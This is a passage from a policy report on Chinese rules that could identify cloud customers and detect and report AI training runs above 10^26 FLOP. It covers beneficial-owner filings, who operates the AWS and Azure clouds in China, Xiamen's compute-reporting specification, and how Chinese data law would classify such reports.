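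Since November 2024 China has also required companies to file their beneficial owners. The rules are in the Measures for the Administration of Beneficial Owner Information, which the People's Bank of China, the central bank, and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued that April. A company must name every natural person who:

- ultimately holds at least 25% of it, directly or through other companies;
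- receives at least 25% of its profits or controls at least 25% of its votes; or
- controls it in some other way, alone or with others.

If nobody qualifies as a beneficial owner, the company names the person who runs it. Companies owned entirely by natural persons can claim an exemption if their registered capital is no more than RMB 10 million and nobody else controls or benefits from them. The filing covers the owner's nationality, date of birth, address and identity document, which is close to what Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to collect. The 25% threshold matches the American definition they borrowed.

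China therefore has the information, but its cloud companies cannot access it. The central bank opens the database to state agencies and to banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties. The fraud law likewise requires banks and payment companies to identify beneficial owners (Article 15), but requires cloud companies only to identify the customer (Article 21). Beijing could add large cloud rentals to the permitted uses of the database. It would be simpler to require the customer to provide a copy of its own filing before renting more than a set number of chips. That would need a new rule for cloud companies, but no change to the database.

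Even a truthful filing can leave out an owner who interests a foreign government. Suppose a founder holds 60% of the Hangzhou developer, an investment fund holds the other 40%, and one investor supplied half of the fund's money. That investor's 20% share of the developer is below the threshold, so the filing doesn't have to name them unless they also control the fund. Western registers that use a 25% threshold can leave out similar owners.

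### What the chips are for

No law now in force requires a Chinese cloud company to ask customers what they will do with its chips. The business scope on a customer's licence is no substitute for asking, because an entry such as "software development" would fit both a company that trains a large model and one that writes accounting programs.

Chinese law already includes some purpose checks. Under the fraud law, mobile app distributors must verify what each app does and what it is for, and telephone companies must limit the uses of SIM cards made for connected devices. A duty to ask customers why they are renting large amounts of computing power would extend this approach.

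The police ministry's draft cybercrime law, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), would make anyone who arranges server hosting or rents server space register a true identity, an installation address and a "scope of use". That phrase probably concerns where and how a customer uses a connection more than AI training, since the rest of the article is about network and telephone lines. Another article forbids anyone to pool or lease computing power to a person they know is committing crimes online. It gives providers little reason to ask about a customer's purpose, because a provider that never asks can seldom be shown to have known about the crimes.

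The draft may also take a long time to become law. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* still listed it as not enacted in February 2026, after five straight years as a reserve item on the legislature's annual plan.

### Borrowed and resold accounts

A verified account is useful to a regulator only while the verified customer uses it. Article 31 of the fraud law bans selling, renting or lending internet accounts, and helping someone else through a real-name check. Offenders lose their profits and pay a fine of up to ten times that amount. If they made less than RMB 20,000, the fine can still reach RMB 200,000, and in serious cases the police can detain them for up to 15 days.

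Chinese courts counted 25,000 cases of assisting cybercrime in 2025, according to a Supreme People's Court report described in *Chinese courts intensify crackdown on cyber crimes* (Cao, 2026). The offence is best known for cases of people lending out bank cards and SIM cards, and the total does not show how many cases involved cloud accounts. The figure is evidence that people in China trade verified identities on a large scale and that the state prosecutes them for it, but not that anyone has used a traded identity to rent a large AI cluster.

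A developer is unlikely to obtain 20,000 accelerators at once through a borrowed account, because a sales team would negotiate an order of that size. Borrowed accounts are more plausible for many small rentals. Alibaba Cloud advises business users to verify as companies but does not require it, so an employee could open an account as an individual and use it for work. A developer could also rent 1,000 accelerators through each of 20 shell companies, all of which would pass the identity check with genuine documents.

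China has a tool against this in other industries. A national system counts how many SIM cards a person holds across all telephone companies, and banks have a similar system for accounts. The fraud law doesn't create one for cloud accounts. The draft cybercrime law would require service providers to cap the number of online accounts a customer can open and to repeat identity checks when account activity is unusual. Caixin's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026) describes the draft's targets as anonymous SIM cards, bank accounts and internet infrastructure used by criminal syndicates. For a customer standard, a count of accelerators would be more useful than a count of accounts. It would have to add up the accelerators that each company and its owners rent from every provider, which again depends on access to the ownership filings.

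Resale is harder to deal with because much of it is legitimate. A company may rent a whole cluster and sublet it to others as its own cloud service. Article 21 requires the reseller to check its customers, but not to give their names to the company that owns the chips. The owner therefore sees only one large customer, even if the reseller has 50 customers of its own.

Chinese law solved a similar problem with SIM cards for connected devices. A company that resells these cards inside its products must record who the users are and send their verified identities and its sales figures to the telephone company. This method would tell a cloud provider more about who its resellers' customers are than the yearly certificates in the American proposal, though resellers would dislike giving their customer lists to a possible competitor. A common standard could reduce this problem by requiring names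 only for customers above the reporting threshold.

### The Hangzhou developer's file

By the time the Hangzhou developer signs its contract, the provider would have the developer's name, registered address and credit code, its legal representative's identity number, and an account in the developer's name at a bank or payment company. The provider's own records would show the site, the chips, the dates and the total FLOP.

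The provider would have to ask the developer for two of the eight fields in the report, the owner and the purpose, and would need a legal basis to refuse the rental if the developer did not answer. It should also ask whether anyone else will use the chips. The developer could answer all three questions with a copy of its beneficial-owner filing, a signed statement of purpose and a list of any companies it plans to sublet to. The provider could check the filing against the public list of shareholders, but it could not independently confirm the other two answers before the run began.

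## Decide which company must answer for a cloud in China

A standard has to specify which company must keep the customer's file and report large training runs. Alibaba Cloud is a simple case because the same group owns the brand, runs the service and signs the contracts. But Amazon and Microsoft do not run the Chinese clouds that carry their names, and a developer that trains on its own machines has no cloud company.

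### The licence to rent out servers

Chinese law treats cloud computing as a telecommunications service. A company that rents servers to the public needs an internet data centre licence, which is category B11 in the official catalogue of value-added telecommunications services. Cloud computing falls under this licence as a subcategory called "internet resource collaboration", according to the lawyers Jiang, Zhang and Guo (2024). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology or its provincial offices issue the licence.

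The requirements for a licence are modest. White & Case's *Breaking barriers* puts the minimum registered capital at RMB 10 million for a nationwide business and RMB 1 million for a business in one province. Officials also inspect the data centre on site. At $1 per chip-hour, the Hangzhou developer's rental alone would cost nearly 60 times the nationwide minimum, so the licence is poor evidence that a company has the staff or money to run a serious customer check. But licensing gives the ministry a named company, a site it has seen and the power to take the licence away.

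The operator's licence is separate from the website filing, which the customer must make. A commercial website also needs its own licence, and the cloud company can refuse service to a customer who lacks the filing or a required licence. The website's owner must also register with the local police within 30 days of the site going online, according to Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*.

### What foreign companies may own

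Until 2024, foreign companies could rarely hold a data centre licence. Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits for Data Center* lists two exceptions. Qualifying investors from Hong Kong and Macau could own up to 50% of a licensed company, and any foreign investor could own a data centre in Hainan outright if it served only customers in Hainan or abroad. Microsoft's playbook instead describes a general requirement that foreign investment stay below 50%. The law firm's account is probably more reliable because it covers data centres specifically, while a 50% cap applied to several other online services.

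In April 2024, the ministry announced it would lift the limits on foreign ownership in four pilot areas: Beijing, Shenzhen, Hainan and two parts of Shanghai. Under its Circular 107, a foreign company can own a data centre outright and serve customers throughout China, but the company and its equipment must be in the same pilot area. Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheaper, are outside the pilot. The ministry can also end the pilot early in an area where companies often break the law or security supervision fails. The law firm Morrison Foerster had not seen such a clause in earlier market openings and thought it might put off cautious investors.

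The number of foreign companies that have opened data centres under the pilot is unclear. The first 13 approvals came in February 2025, with four each in Beijing and Shanghai, three in Shenzhen and two in Hainan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China expands foreign investment in telecom sector with pilot program in Shanghai* (2025). White & Case found that most of these companies had approval for online information services and that none appeared to be a data-centre operator.

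Xinhua's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026) gives the total as of June 2026. The ministry includes data centres among the services these companies can provide but does not publish a figure for each service, so the number of wholly foreign-owned clouds could still be very small. In January, Xinhua's *China to expand services sector opening-up pilot program to nine more cities* (2026) reported on a broader services pilot that also covers telecommunications, but the June announcement still named only the original four areas for lifting the ownership limits.

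### Who runs Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

Western cloud companies dealt with the ownership limits by licensing their brands and technology to Chinese companies. The Chinese company holds the data centre licence and sells the service, and the Western company receives fees.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has two such partners. In July 2016, Amazon authorised Beijing Sinnet Technology to run its Beijing region (Marbridge Daily, 2017). The next year Sinnet agreed to buy servers and other operating assets for up to RMB 2 billion, then about $301 million (Tang (2017), in *China's Sinnet Technology Inks USD301 Mln Deal to Provide Cloud Services*). The stated purpose was to comply fully with Chinese law. Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology runs the other region, in north-western China. AWS says its role is to supply both licence holders with technology, guidance and expertise. The Beijing arrangement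 was still in place in June 2026, when Sinnet (2026) updated its service terms.

Microsoft's partner in China is Shanghai Blue Cloud, a subsidiary of the Chinese data-centre company 21Vianet. Shanghai Blue Cloud runs Azure there using technology licensed from Microsoft, on machines physically separate from the rest of Azure.

The customer agreement that Western Cloud Data (2025) publishes for Ningxia sets out in detail who does what:

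- **The contract.** The customer signs with Western Cloud Data. Amazon's local affiliate appears among the "Technical Providers", which develop and maintain the technology but are not parties to the agreement. Chinese law governs it, and disputes go to arbitration in Beijing.
- **The identity check.** Western Cloud Data asks for a business licence or an official identity document. It can suspend or close the account of a customer who does not supply one.
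- **The records.** Western Cloud Data stores customers' content on equipment in China that the agreement describes as "within our control". Names, contact details and billing information count as account information and come under a separate privacy policy.
- **The authorities.** Western Cloud Data may disclose a customer's content when the law or a government request makes it necessary. It may also end the service for the same reason.

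The Sinnet (2025) agreement for Beijing likewise makes Sinnet the contracting party. One customer account can work in both regions, but each operator provides its service under a separate contract. A developer could therefore split a training run between Beijing and Ningxia and keep each operator's share below the reporting threshold. The Ningxia agreement already gives Sinnet access to account information and lets Western Cloud Data tell it about suspended accounts, so a standard would only need to add usage figures for the operators to catch this.

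The agreement also forbids customers to resell the service. If they comply, the operator won't have resellers whose customers it doesn't know. But a customer can still let other people or companies use its account, and is responsible for what they do. Western Cloud Data would therefore have to ask a large customer whether it was training its own model or someone else's.

Azure customers in China sign with 21Vianet. Some also sign with a sales partner, which sets the price and collects the money. In those cases, 21Vianet would know the customer and have the usage records, but the partner would have the payment records. A standard that requires information on the source of payment would have to cover both companies.

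These contracts leave Amazon with some involvement. Its affiliates maintain the technology in Ningxia, so their engineers may see some of what the machines are doing, although the agreement does not specify how much. Western Cloud Data can also close accounts immediately if a technology supplier ends the relationship, which suggests how much it depends on Amazon. And customers must pay for the time either company's staff spend answering subpoenas in certain disputes, so the drafters expected that Amazon's affiliates might receive subpoenas.

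### Washington asks Amazon about a run in Ningxia

Suppose a customer in Ningxia starts a training run that will exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the US government asks Amazon who the customer is. This scenario is unlikely, but it tests the rules. AWS has listed P3 servers among the additions to its Chinese regions, and these use Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. A customer would need about 129,000 V100s running at 40% of peak speed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 180 days. The operators may have newer chips now, but US export controls limit which ones they can buy.

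If the standard makes the licensed operator responsible, Western Cloud Data reports the run to a Chinese regulator. That company has the contract, the identity papers and the bills, and China can enforce the duty through its licence. Circular 107 already tells provincial communications offices to set up company reporting and regular spot checks for foreign-owned firms in the pilot, so a reporting duty for licence holders would not be new. The drawback for Washington is that Amazon gives it only the operator's name, and it has to rely on Beijing to pass on the rest.

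The US government might prefer to hold the brand owner responsible, because it can fine an American company. Amazon would then have to get the customer's details from Western Cloud Data, but Chinese law may forbid Western Cloud Data to provide them for a foreign government. US courts can order American companies to produce records they control abroad, but Amazon could cite the Ningxia agreement as evidence that it does not control these records. The 2024 US proposal would have covered some foreign companies through their American suppliers, but only if they were resellers, and Western Cloud Data could argue that it is not a reseller because it operates its own service.

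A brand rule would also encourage Amazon to know as little as possible about customers in Ningxia, since it might have to report anything its engineers saw. Both sides would have to accept the rule, so Alibaba would answer to Beijing for customers of its data centres in Europe, which European governments would probably resist.

The third option is to hold whoever controls the chips responsible. In Ningxia that would again be Western Cloud Data, based on the wording of its own agreement, so Amazon would give Washington the same answer as under the licence rule. Control is harder to establish at some other sites. White & Case describe a structure, common among data-centre companies listed abroad, in which a foreign investor's Chinese subsidiary owns the buildings and equipment. The subsidiary leases them to a Chinese company that holds the licence and is owned by the founders or their nominees.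 Contracts give the investor control over the licence holder.

In that structure, the investor's subsidiary would be responsible under a test of ownership, and the investor would be responsible under a test of ultimate control, though neither may ever have seen a customer's file. A better test would be which company can assign the chips to a user and stop the run. That company would usually have the usage logs as well.

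The pilots could eventually reduce the problem. If Amazon opened a wholly owned data centre in Shanghai, its Chinese subsidiary would hold the approval, sign the contracts and control the machines. The Amazon group would then be responsible under all three rules, though the subsidiary would still have to obey Chinese law before it answered the US government.

### Clusters that nobody rents

A rule about customers does not cover any developer that owns its chips. According to Morrison Foerster, a company needs a value-added telecommunications licence to offer services to the public, so a developer that uses a cluster only for its own models does not appear to need one. It also has no customer to identify and no rental bill from which to calculate the total FLOP.

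If the Hangzhou developer bought its 20,000 accelerators instead of renting them, it could do the same training in the same building in Inner Mongolia with no cloud company to report it. It might still rent floor space and get electricity from the building's operator. The fraud law covers server hosting, so the operator would have to check the developer's identity. The operator would also know roughly how much power the machines used, but it would not have the logs that show how many chips were running or for how long.

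A customer rule would also miss Alibaba's own Qwen developers, even if they used the same data centre as outside companies renting its chips. Heim and colleagues propose treating such a company as its own provider, which would close that gap. This would also work for the Hangzhou developer, but only if the standard defined a provider by its chips rather than its licence.

Beijing may be moving more computing into rented clouds. Trivium China's *Beijing tackles its compute shortage with a push for public cloud* (2026) describes a call to support public cloud services in that year's Government Work Report as a reversal of policy. If companies respond by renting more computing, a customer rule would cover more training, but developers could still avoid the rule by buying their own chips.

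A standard could instead make owners report large clusters, as the 2023 US order did. That order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would be too high to cover the Hangzhou developer, since 20,000 H100s have only about a fifth of that speed. The threshold would have to be about 8 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 8,000 H100s, to cover every cluster that could perform 10^26 FLOP within a year at 40% of its peak speed.

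### A duty that covers both

The best rule would probably require the licensed operator to report on chips it rents out, and any other company that controls a cluster above the threshold to report on itself. The brand owner would only have to tell a government, if asked, which company operates the service.

| Case | Licensed operator | Brand owner | Controller of the chips | Who reports under the combined rule |
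|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou developer rents from a Chinese cloud in Inner Mongolia | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Customer rents from the AWS region in Ningxia | Western Cloud Data | Amazon | Western Cloud Data | Western Cloud Data |
| Customer rents from a data centre with a foreign investor behind it | The Chinese licence holder | Whoever owns the brand | Depends on the contracts | The Chinese licence holder |
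| Alibaba trains Qwen on its own chips | Alibaba, but with no outside customer | Alibaba | Alibaba | Alibaba |
| Hangzhou developer trains on its own chips | Nobody | Nobody | The developer | The developer |

China could make the operator's duty a condition of the data centre licence. The duty on private clusters would need a new rule, because their owners may not have a telecommunications licence that the ministry could attach it to. That duty would also need the inspections that Heim and colleagues suggest for firms that report on themselves.

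Amazon could go somewhat further than naming Western Cloud Data as the operator by making its technology licence conditional on the company following the common standard. It could enforce this condition because the company depends on the technology. Beijing would be more likely to tolerate this if the reports went only to Chinese regulators and Amazon never saw them.

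## Detect and report large training runs inside China

The Chinese government already collects a lot of information about where the country's computing power is and how much of it is in use. No published programme appears to show the government how many operations a customer's training run performs, so a duty to report large runs would be new. But at least one city asks its computing centres for most of the data needed to detect such a run, and China could build on this.

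Government monitoring can cover four different things:

- **Installed capacity:** how many chips a site has and how fast they are.
- **Utilisation:** how much of that capacity is rented out or busy.
- **The customer:** which company uses the chips.
- **The job:** what the chips are computing, and how many operations a training run takes.

Chinese plans often promise "monitoring" without specifying whether that means tracking data centres' capacity and utilisation or detecting large training runs. A government could know both figures for every data centre in the country and still miss a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

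### Capacity and utilisation

Since 2022, a state programme called "East Data, West Computing" has steered new data centres from eastern China towards inland regions with cheaper land and electricity. The National Development and Reform Commission now counts eight national hubs, ten clusters of data centres and three zones where computing and electricity are planned together, according to People's Daily (2026). Inner Mongolia is one of the hubs. Local governments and state-owned companies have also built many data centres for AI, called "intelligent-computing centres".

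Officials give computing capacity in PFLOPS (10^15 FLOP per second), often shortened to "P", or in EFLOPS, which are 1,000 times larger. China had 788 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2025 (Zhu, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, 2025). Capacity roughly doubled to 1,590 EFLOPS by December (CCPIT, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power as digital integration*, 2026) and reached 1,882 EFLOPS by the end of March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). By the end of June 2026, it was 2.8 times the level of a year earlier, or about 2,200 EFLOPS (Wallstreetcn, *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences*, 2026). Some of the increase could come from more complete counting.

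At 40% of peak speed, the national total of 2,200 EFLOPS would be enough for nearly 280 training runs a year of 10^26 FLOP each. The total therefore doesn't show whether Chinese developers carried out many such runs or none.

The utilisation figures are less reliable. In China Securities Journal's *算力网建设序幕拉开* (2026), the head of Infinigence AI, which sells software for pooling different chips, puts average utilisation at AI computing centres below 60%. An executive at the computer maker Sugon told Guiyang Daily (2026) that scheduling work across centres had raised utilisation on the national supercomputing network from under 50% to full load. Both companies sell remedies for idle chips, and they may be measuring different things, since a centre can count a chip as used when a customer has rented it or only when it is working. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology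 (CAICT), a state research institute, has less reason to exaggerate. Its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) also finds that utilisation varies widely and that centres led by local governments have particular room to improve.

### What the national platforms collect

The industry ministry runs a census of computing centres. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) passed on the ministry's request to register every centre with more than 100 standard racks on the China Computing Power Platform. A standard rack draws 2.5 kW, so the threshold is 250 kW. At a modest 400 watts each, the Hangzhou developer's 20,000 accelerators would need at least 8,000 kW, so its site in Inner Mongolia would be far above the threshold if the same rule applied there. But the census is evidence only that the state knows about installed capacity.

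The platform also brings together buyers and sellers of computing power. The first ten provinces connected their own platforms to it in August 2025, but Inner Mongolia was not among them. The target is to connect all 31 by 2028. Zhu reports just over 1,000 registered business users and 100 providers, which is small for a national market.

The ministry is building a second system to link computing centres with different owners. Its *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025) calls for standard identifiers for "public" computing power by 2026 and basic interconnection across the country by 2028. The word "public" probably refers to computing power offered to outside customers, which would leave out clusters that developers keep for themselves. The ministry's plan for the network's regional and industry nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, describes how it should work:

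1. A provider registers with a service centre and receives a unique identifier for its computing resources, which goes on file at the national node.
2. Companies that resell or schedule computing power register as well.
3. A customer tells the service centre what it needs, and the centre searches for suitable chips and network links.
4. Monitoring software collects "business information" from data centres, platforms, schedulers and applications in real time, and the regional node sends it to the national one.

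The last step comes closest to monitoring individual jobs. Local communications regulators build the monitoring system, so it is meant for supervision as well as trade. But the plan does not define "business information", which could include the customer's name. Scheduling also requires some information about the job, and a China Mobile product manager quoted in People's Daily (2026) mentions its urgency, its budget and the type of chip it needs. None of these is a count of operations, and a developer that rents directly from a cloud company may never send its job through the scheduler.

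The network is also unfinished. In December 2025, Webull carried a report that regional platforms, including one in Inner Mongolia, were still testing connections. A month later, CAICT wrote in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) that computing power spread across regions and owners was still hard to find, move and use well. If the network has trouble locating available chips, it probably can't follow a training run across several clouds.

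### What Shanghai and Xiamen ask for

Cities run their own platforms, and some collect more than the national ones are known to collect. Shanghai's requirements are fairly modest. The city's notice *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) requires providers that apply to join its platform to report the type and scale of their computing power, but applying is voluntary.

Xiamen, a port city in south-eastern China, wants much more. The technical specification for its platform, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), tells computing centres to send:

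- the brand, model and speed of every accelerator card;
- each customer's name, industry and unified social credit code;
- the capacity each customer rents per day, divided into Chinese and Nvidia chips;
- how busy each customer's GPUs, memory and network are, for every hour of the day; and
- each contract's value and its start and end dates, with a copy of the contract.

These reports would show the city which customer is using the chips but not what the customer is computing, because the specification has no field for the operations in a job or for whether the job is training. Each contract has a purpose code, but the 13 options are sectors such as smart transport, healthcare and agriculture. A free-text description or the contract itself might mention model training.

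The specification shows what Xiamen asked the centres to send in November 2025, but not what they have sent since. Xiamen could also learn about customers through a subsidy. Until the end of 2025, it paid up to half the cost of rented AI computing, according to Xiamen Municipal Government (2024), which gave companies a reason to identify themselves. The subsidy was capped at RMB 1 million per company per year, so it would give little incentive to a developer whose rental costs tens of millions of dollars.

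Regulators can also use energy records to monitor large sites. Planners review the expected energy use of big projects before construction, and inspectors visit later. Shanghai's 2026 inspections check compliance with energy limits at computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or 2,000 kW, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). Electricity bills can reveal a busy site that its owner never registered, but they don't show who is using the chips.

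| Programme | Installed capacity | Utilisation | Customer | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry's census | Yes, above 100 standard racks | Unclear | No evidence | No evidence |
| National interconnection network | Yes, for registered "public" computing | Planned | Possibly, for jobs sent through it | No evidence of a count of operations |
| Shanghai's city platform | Yes, for providers that join | Unclear | Not in the published notice | No evidence |
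| Xiamen's city platform | Yes, card by card | Yes, by the hour | Yes | No |
| Energy inspections | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | No |

China Securities Journal reports that in June 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission promised to monitor computing resources more closely. This could lead to a national version of Xiamen's system, but the stated aim is to match supply with demand.

### What developers file

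The Cyberspace Administration gets some information from developers. Under China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The filing follows a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms and includes the service's name and form, its field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. During an inspection, the regulator can require the company to explain the source, size and type of its training data.

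That would allow a rough estimate of the compute used in the training run. Training most language models takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token of training text (a word or part of a word). A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token and trains on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations (FLOP). The application form for large models reportedly also asks about the computing resources used in training, though a developer could presumably answer with a list of chips.

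Timing is a bigger weakness than the missing total, because a company files before it launches a service, usually after the training run has ended. The 2023 measures also exempt developers that do not offer the model to the public in China, so the Hangzhou developer could train its model, use it only inside the company and file nothing. China does not appear to have adopted any rule in 2025 or 2026 that requires developers to report a training run above a set number of operations.

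### Is the Hangzhou run large enough to report?

The earlier estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP assumed that the developer's accelerators were as fast as Nvidia's H100. A more realistic Chinese chip is Huawei's Ascend 910C, which published estimates put at roughly 750 to 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Using the higher figure, 40% of peak speed and the 15,552,000 seconds in 180 days:

20,000 × (8 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 15,552,000 ≈ 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP

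The total is half a percent below the threshold of 10^26, so small changes in the assumptions decide whether the provider has to report.

| Speed of each chip (FLOP per second) | Share of peak speed achieved | Total in 180 days | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 trillion (an older Huawei card in Xiamen's specification) | 40% | 3.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 800 trillion | 30% | 7.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 800 trillion | 40% | 9.95 × 10^25 | No, just below |
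| 800 trillion | 45% | 1.12 × 10^26 | Yes |

The provider knows the type and number of chips, but it has no direct measure of the share of peak speed they reach. Xiamen's hourly GPU figures are a poor substitute, because monitoring software often counts a chip as busy whenever it is doing anything. If the software reported 85% and a regulator used that in the formula, the estimate for the run would be 2.1 × 10^26, more than twice the real total. A common standard should either set one assumed share for everyone, such as 40%, or call for the developer's own measurement.

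The standard would also need a rule for interrupted training runs. A Chinese government list of research tasks, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, sets 30 days of stable training on 10,000 chips as a target for 2026. A 180-day run on 20,000 chips would therefore probably stop and restart several times. Every restart from a saved copy of the model should count towards the same run. Otherwise, ordinary breakdowns would split a large run into parts that each fall below the threshold.

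### Splitting the run between two clouds

Suppose the developer achieves 45% of peak speed, which puts the run at 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer could rent 10,000 chips from each of two cloud companies and train at both sites at once. Each company would calculate 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP from its own records, and neither would have to report anything.

Fang Lei, the chairman of the Chinese cloud company DataCanvas, describes this kind of purchase as a normal commercial choice. He told China Securities Journal that a model developer could buy some computing from his company and some from another, then use the two sites together over a fast private line. He also said that the annual rent for a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing had fallen in two years from over RMB 1 million to between RMB 200,000 and 300,000. Fang's company sells computing power, and he gave no example of a large model trained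 this way.

Training on both sites at once would be slower than he implies, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, one full exchange is 800 gigabytes and takes about 64 seconds over a 100-gigabit line. A cluster of 20,000 chips might finish a training step in less than ten seconds. The developer would have to rent many more lines, compress the updates or exchange them less often, which can make the model worse.

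Using the clouds one after the other would be much easier. The developer could rent all 20,000 chips from the first company for 90 days, save the model, and continue training with the second company for another 90. The saved files for a model of this size might total six terabytes, which the same line could carry in under ten minutes. Each company would again see only half the run. The developer would need a second cluster with compatible chips, but no fast link between the sites during training.

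Few places could host even half of such a run. CAICT says that training a large foundation model needs a cluster of about 10,000 high-end cards. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has total computing power of more than 125,000 P, according to Lian (2026), and the Hangzhou developer's 16,000 P would be about 13% of that. Regulators could therefore start with a fairly short list of sites and ask each to name its largest customers.

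### Matching the records

Regulators could detect both kinds of splitting with two items in Xiamen's specification, the customer's credit code and the capacity it rents each day. A national office would collect these from every provider and add up each customer's daily figures over the past year.

The total would be in P-days, where one P-day is a capacity of 1 PFLOPS rented for a day. At 40% of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million P-days. The Hangzhou developer would use 2.88 million, whether it rented from one company or from two, together or in turn. Since the share of peak speed is uncertain, the office could start asking questions at 2 million. The developer would reach that level on day 125. If it split the run, neither provider would see more than 1.44 million. The cryptographic matching that Egan and Heim suggest would be unnecessary inside China, because a regulator can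 order both companies to hand over their records.

A developer could still avoid a match by renting through two subsidiaries, unless the office could also use the central bank's ownership filings. Xiamen's platform covers only one city, so a run split between Inner Mongolia and Ningxia would go undetected unless the local platforms sent their customer data to the national office.

Some customers, such as the operator of a popular chatbot, would reach 2 million P-days without training anything. The hourly figures would help the office identify them, because training usually keeps chips busy day and night, while chatbot use falls when users are asleep. But a company can also run large batches of other work overnight, so the office would still have to ask the developer what the chips were doing and how many operations any training run took.

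The industry ministry could add the daily capacity figures to the conditions of the data centre licence, though this would not cover developers that own their chips. China would also have to decide when a report is due. Xiamen's centres are supposed to send their data every day, so a national office could learn of the Hangzhou run while it was still in progress. That is not possible with the generative AI filing or the energy inspection.

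## Classify the records under Chinese data law

Chinese law sorts data into classes, mostly by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause. The class determines how carefully a company must protect a record and which procedure it must follow to send it abroad. No published rule appears to put training-run reports in a particular class. The Hangzhou developer's report would probably be ordinary data, apart from the owner's name, which is personal information. A national register of such reports would be much more likely to count as "important data".

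### The legal tests

Personal information is the simplest class. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021 defines it as information about an identified or identifiable person, excluding anonymised information. Identity numbers are sensitive personal information, which the law regulates more strictly, but in the Hangzhou example they stay in the provider's files.

Important data is harder to identify. Under Article 62 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, data is important only if tampering, a leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. It must also concern a specific field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale. Almost any record about AI computing concerns a specific field, so its classification usually depends on whether it could do direct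 harm.

Article 21 of the Data Security Law defines core data, an even more sensitive class, as data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. The 2025 regulations leave the handling of core data to separate rules.

China covers state secrets in a separate law, which it revised in 2024. Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter that has a vital bearing on national security and interests, that an authority has identified as secret through a legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period (LexisNexis, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). A sensitive compute record is therefore not a state secret until an authority classifies it.

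The 2024 revision also added work secrets, which are not state secrets but would have an adverse impact if leaked. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* says the law doesn't define them clearly. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* says they mainly concern government agencies and related entities. Alibaba Cloud's copy of a training-run report would therefore probably not be a work secret, but the industry ministry's copy could be. The status of a state-owned cloud's copy is less certain because the cloud might count as a related entity.

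Anything outside these classes is ordinary data.

### How the national standard grades harm

Companies and officials can apply the definitions using a national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, which took effect on 1 October 2024. The table follows the translation by CISTEC (2024), a Japanese organisation that specialises in trade controls.

| What the harm affects | General harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
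|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Important | Core | Core |
| The economy, social order or the public interest | Ordinary | Important | Core |
| The interests of an organisation or individual | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |

The report is ordinary data if a leak would hurt only the Hangzhou developer, however much money the developer would lose. But even slight direct harm to national security would put it in at least the "important" class, while equally slight harm to the economy would not. The class could therefore depend on whether an official sees the chip dispute with Washington as a matter of trade or security.

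An annex lists 18 factors that can make data important once it meets the harm test. Several of them could apply to computing power:

- Data that bears on China's scientific strength or international competitiveness.
- Data about the core hardware and supply chains of "critical information infrastructure", meaning networks and systems that the country depends on.
- Data about special goods and equipment that others could use to impose discriminatory bans or restrictions on China.
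- Unpublished statistics and the trade secrets of key companies, if they reflect how an important sector is doing.

The annex ends with catch-all entries, one of which mentions the security of artificial intelligence. The standard is only a recommendation. CISTEC notes that an earlier project to write a separate standard on identifying important data went through three drafts in 2022 and ended without approval.

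### Who decides

Under Article 29 of the 2025 regulations, the company must first identify its important data and declare it to the authorities. If the responsible region or ministry confirms that the data is important, it must notify the company or publish the decision. Each region and ministry also draws up its own catalogue of important data, and a national body for data security coordinates this work.

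The industry ministry would be the natural authority for a cloud company, since cloud computing is a telecommunications service under Chinese law. But Inner Mongolia could also claim a say because the data centre is there, and Zhejiang could because it is the developer's home province.

Under Article 37, a company that has identified and declared its data under the rules need not apply for an export security assessment for important data unless a region or ministry has notified it or announced that the data is important. The data may still count as important for other purposes. Because the exemption is worded for companies that have declared their data, a cloud company that never did so might be unable to rely on it. It would also risk a fine, which can reach RMB 2 million in serious cases.

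Cloud companies nevertheless have a reason to hesitate before making a formal declaration. DLA Piper's *China's free trade zone negative lists* (2026) advises caution because strict duties follow if the regulator agrees that the data is important.

### What the catalogues mention

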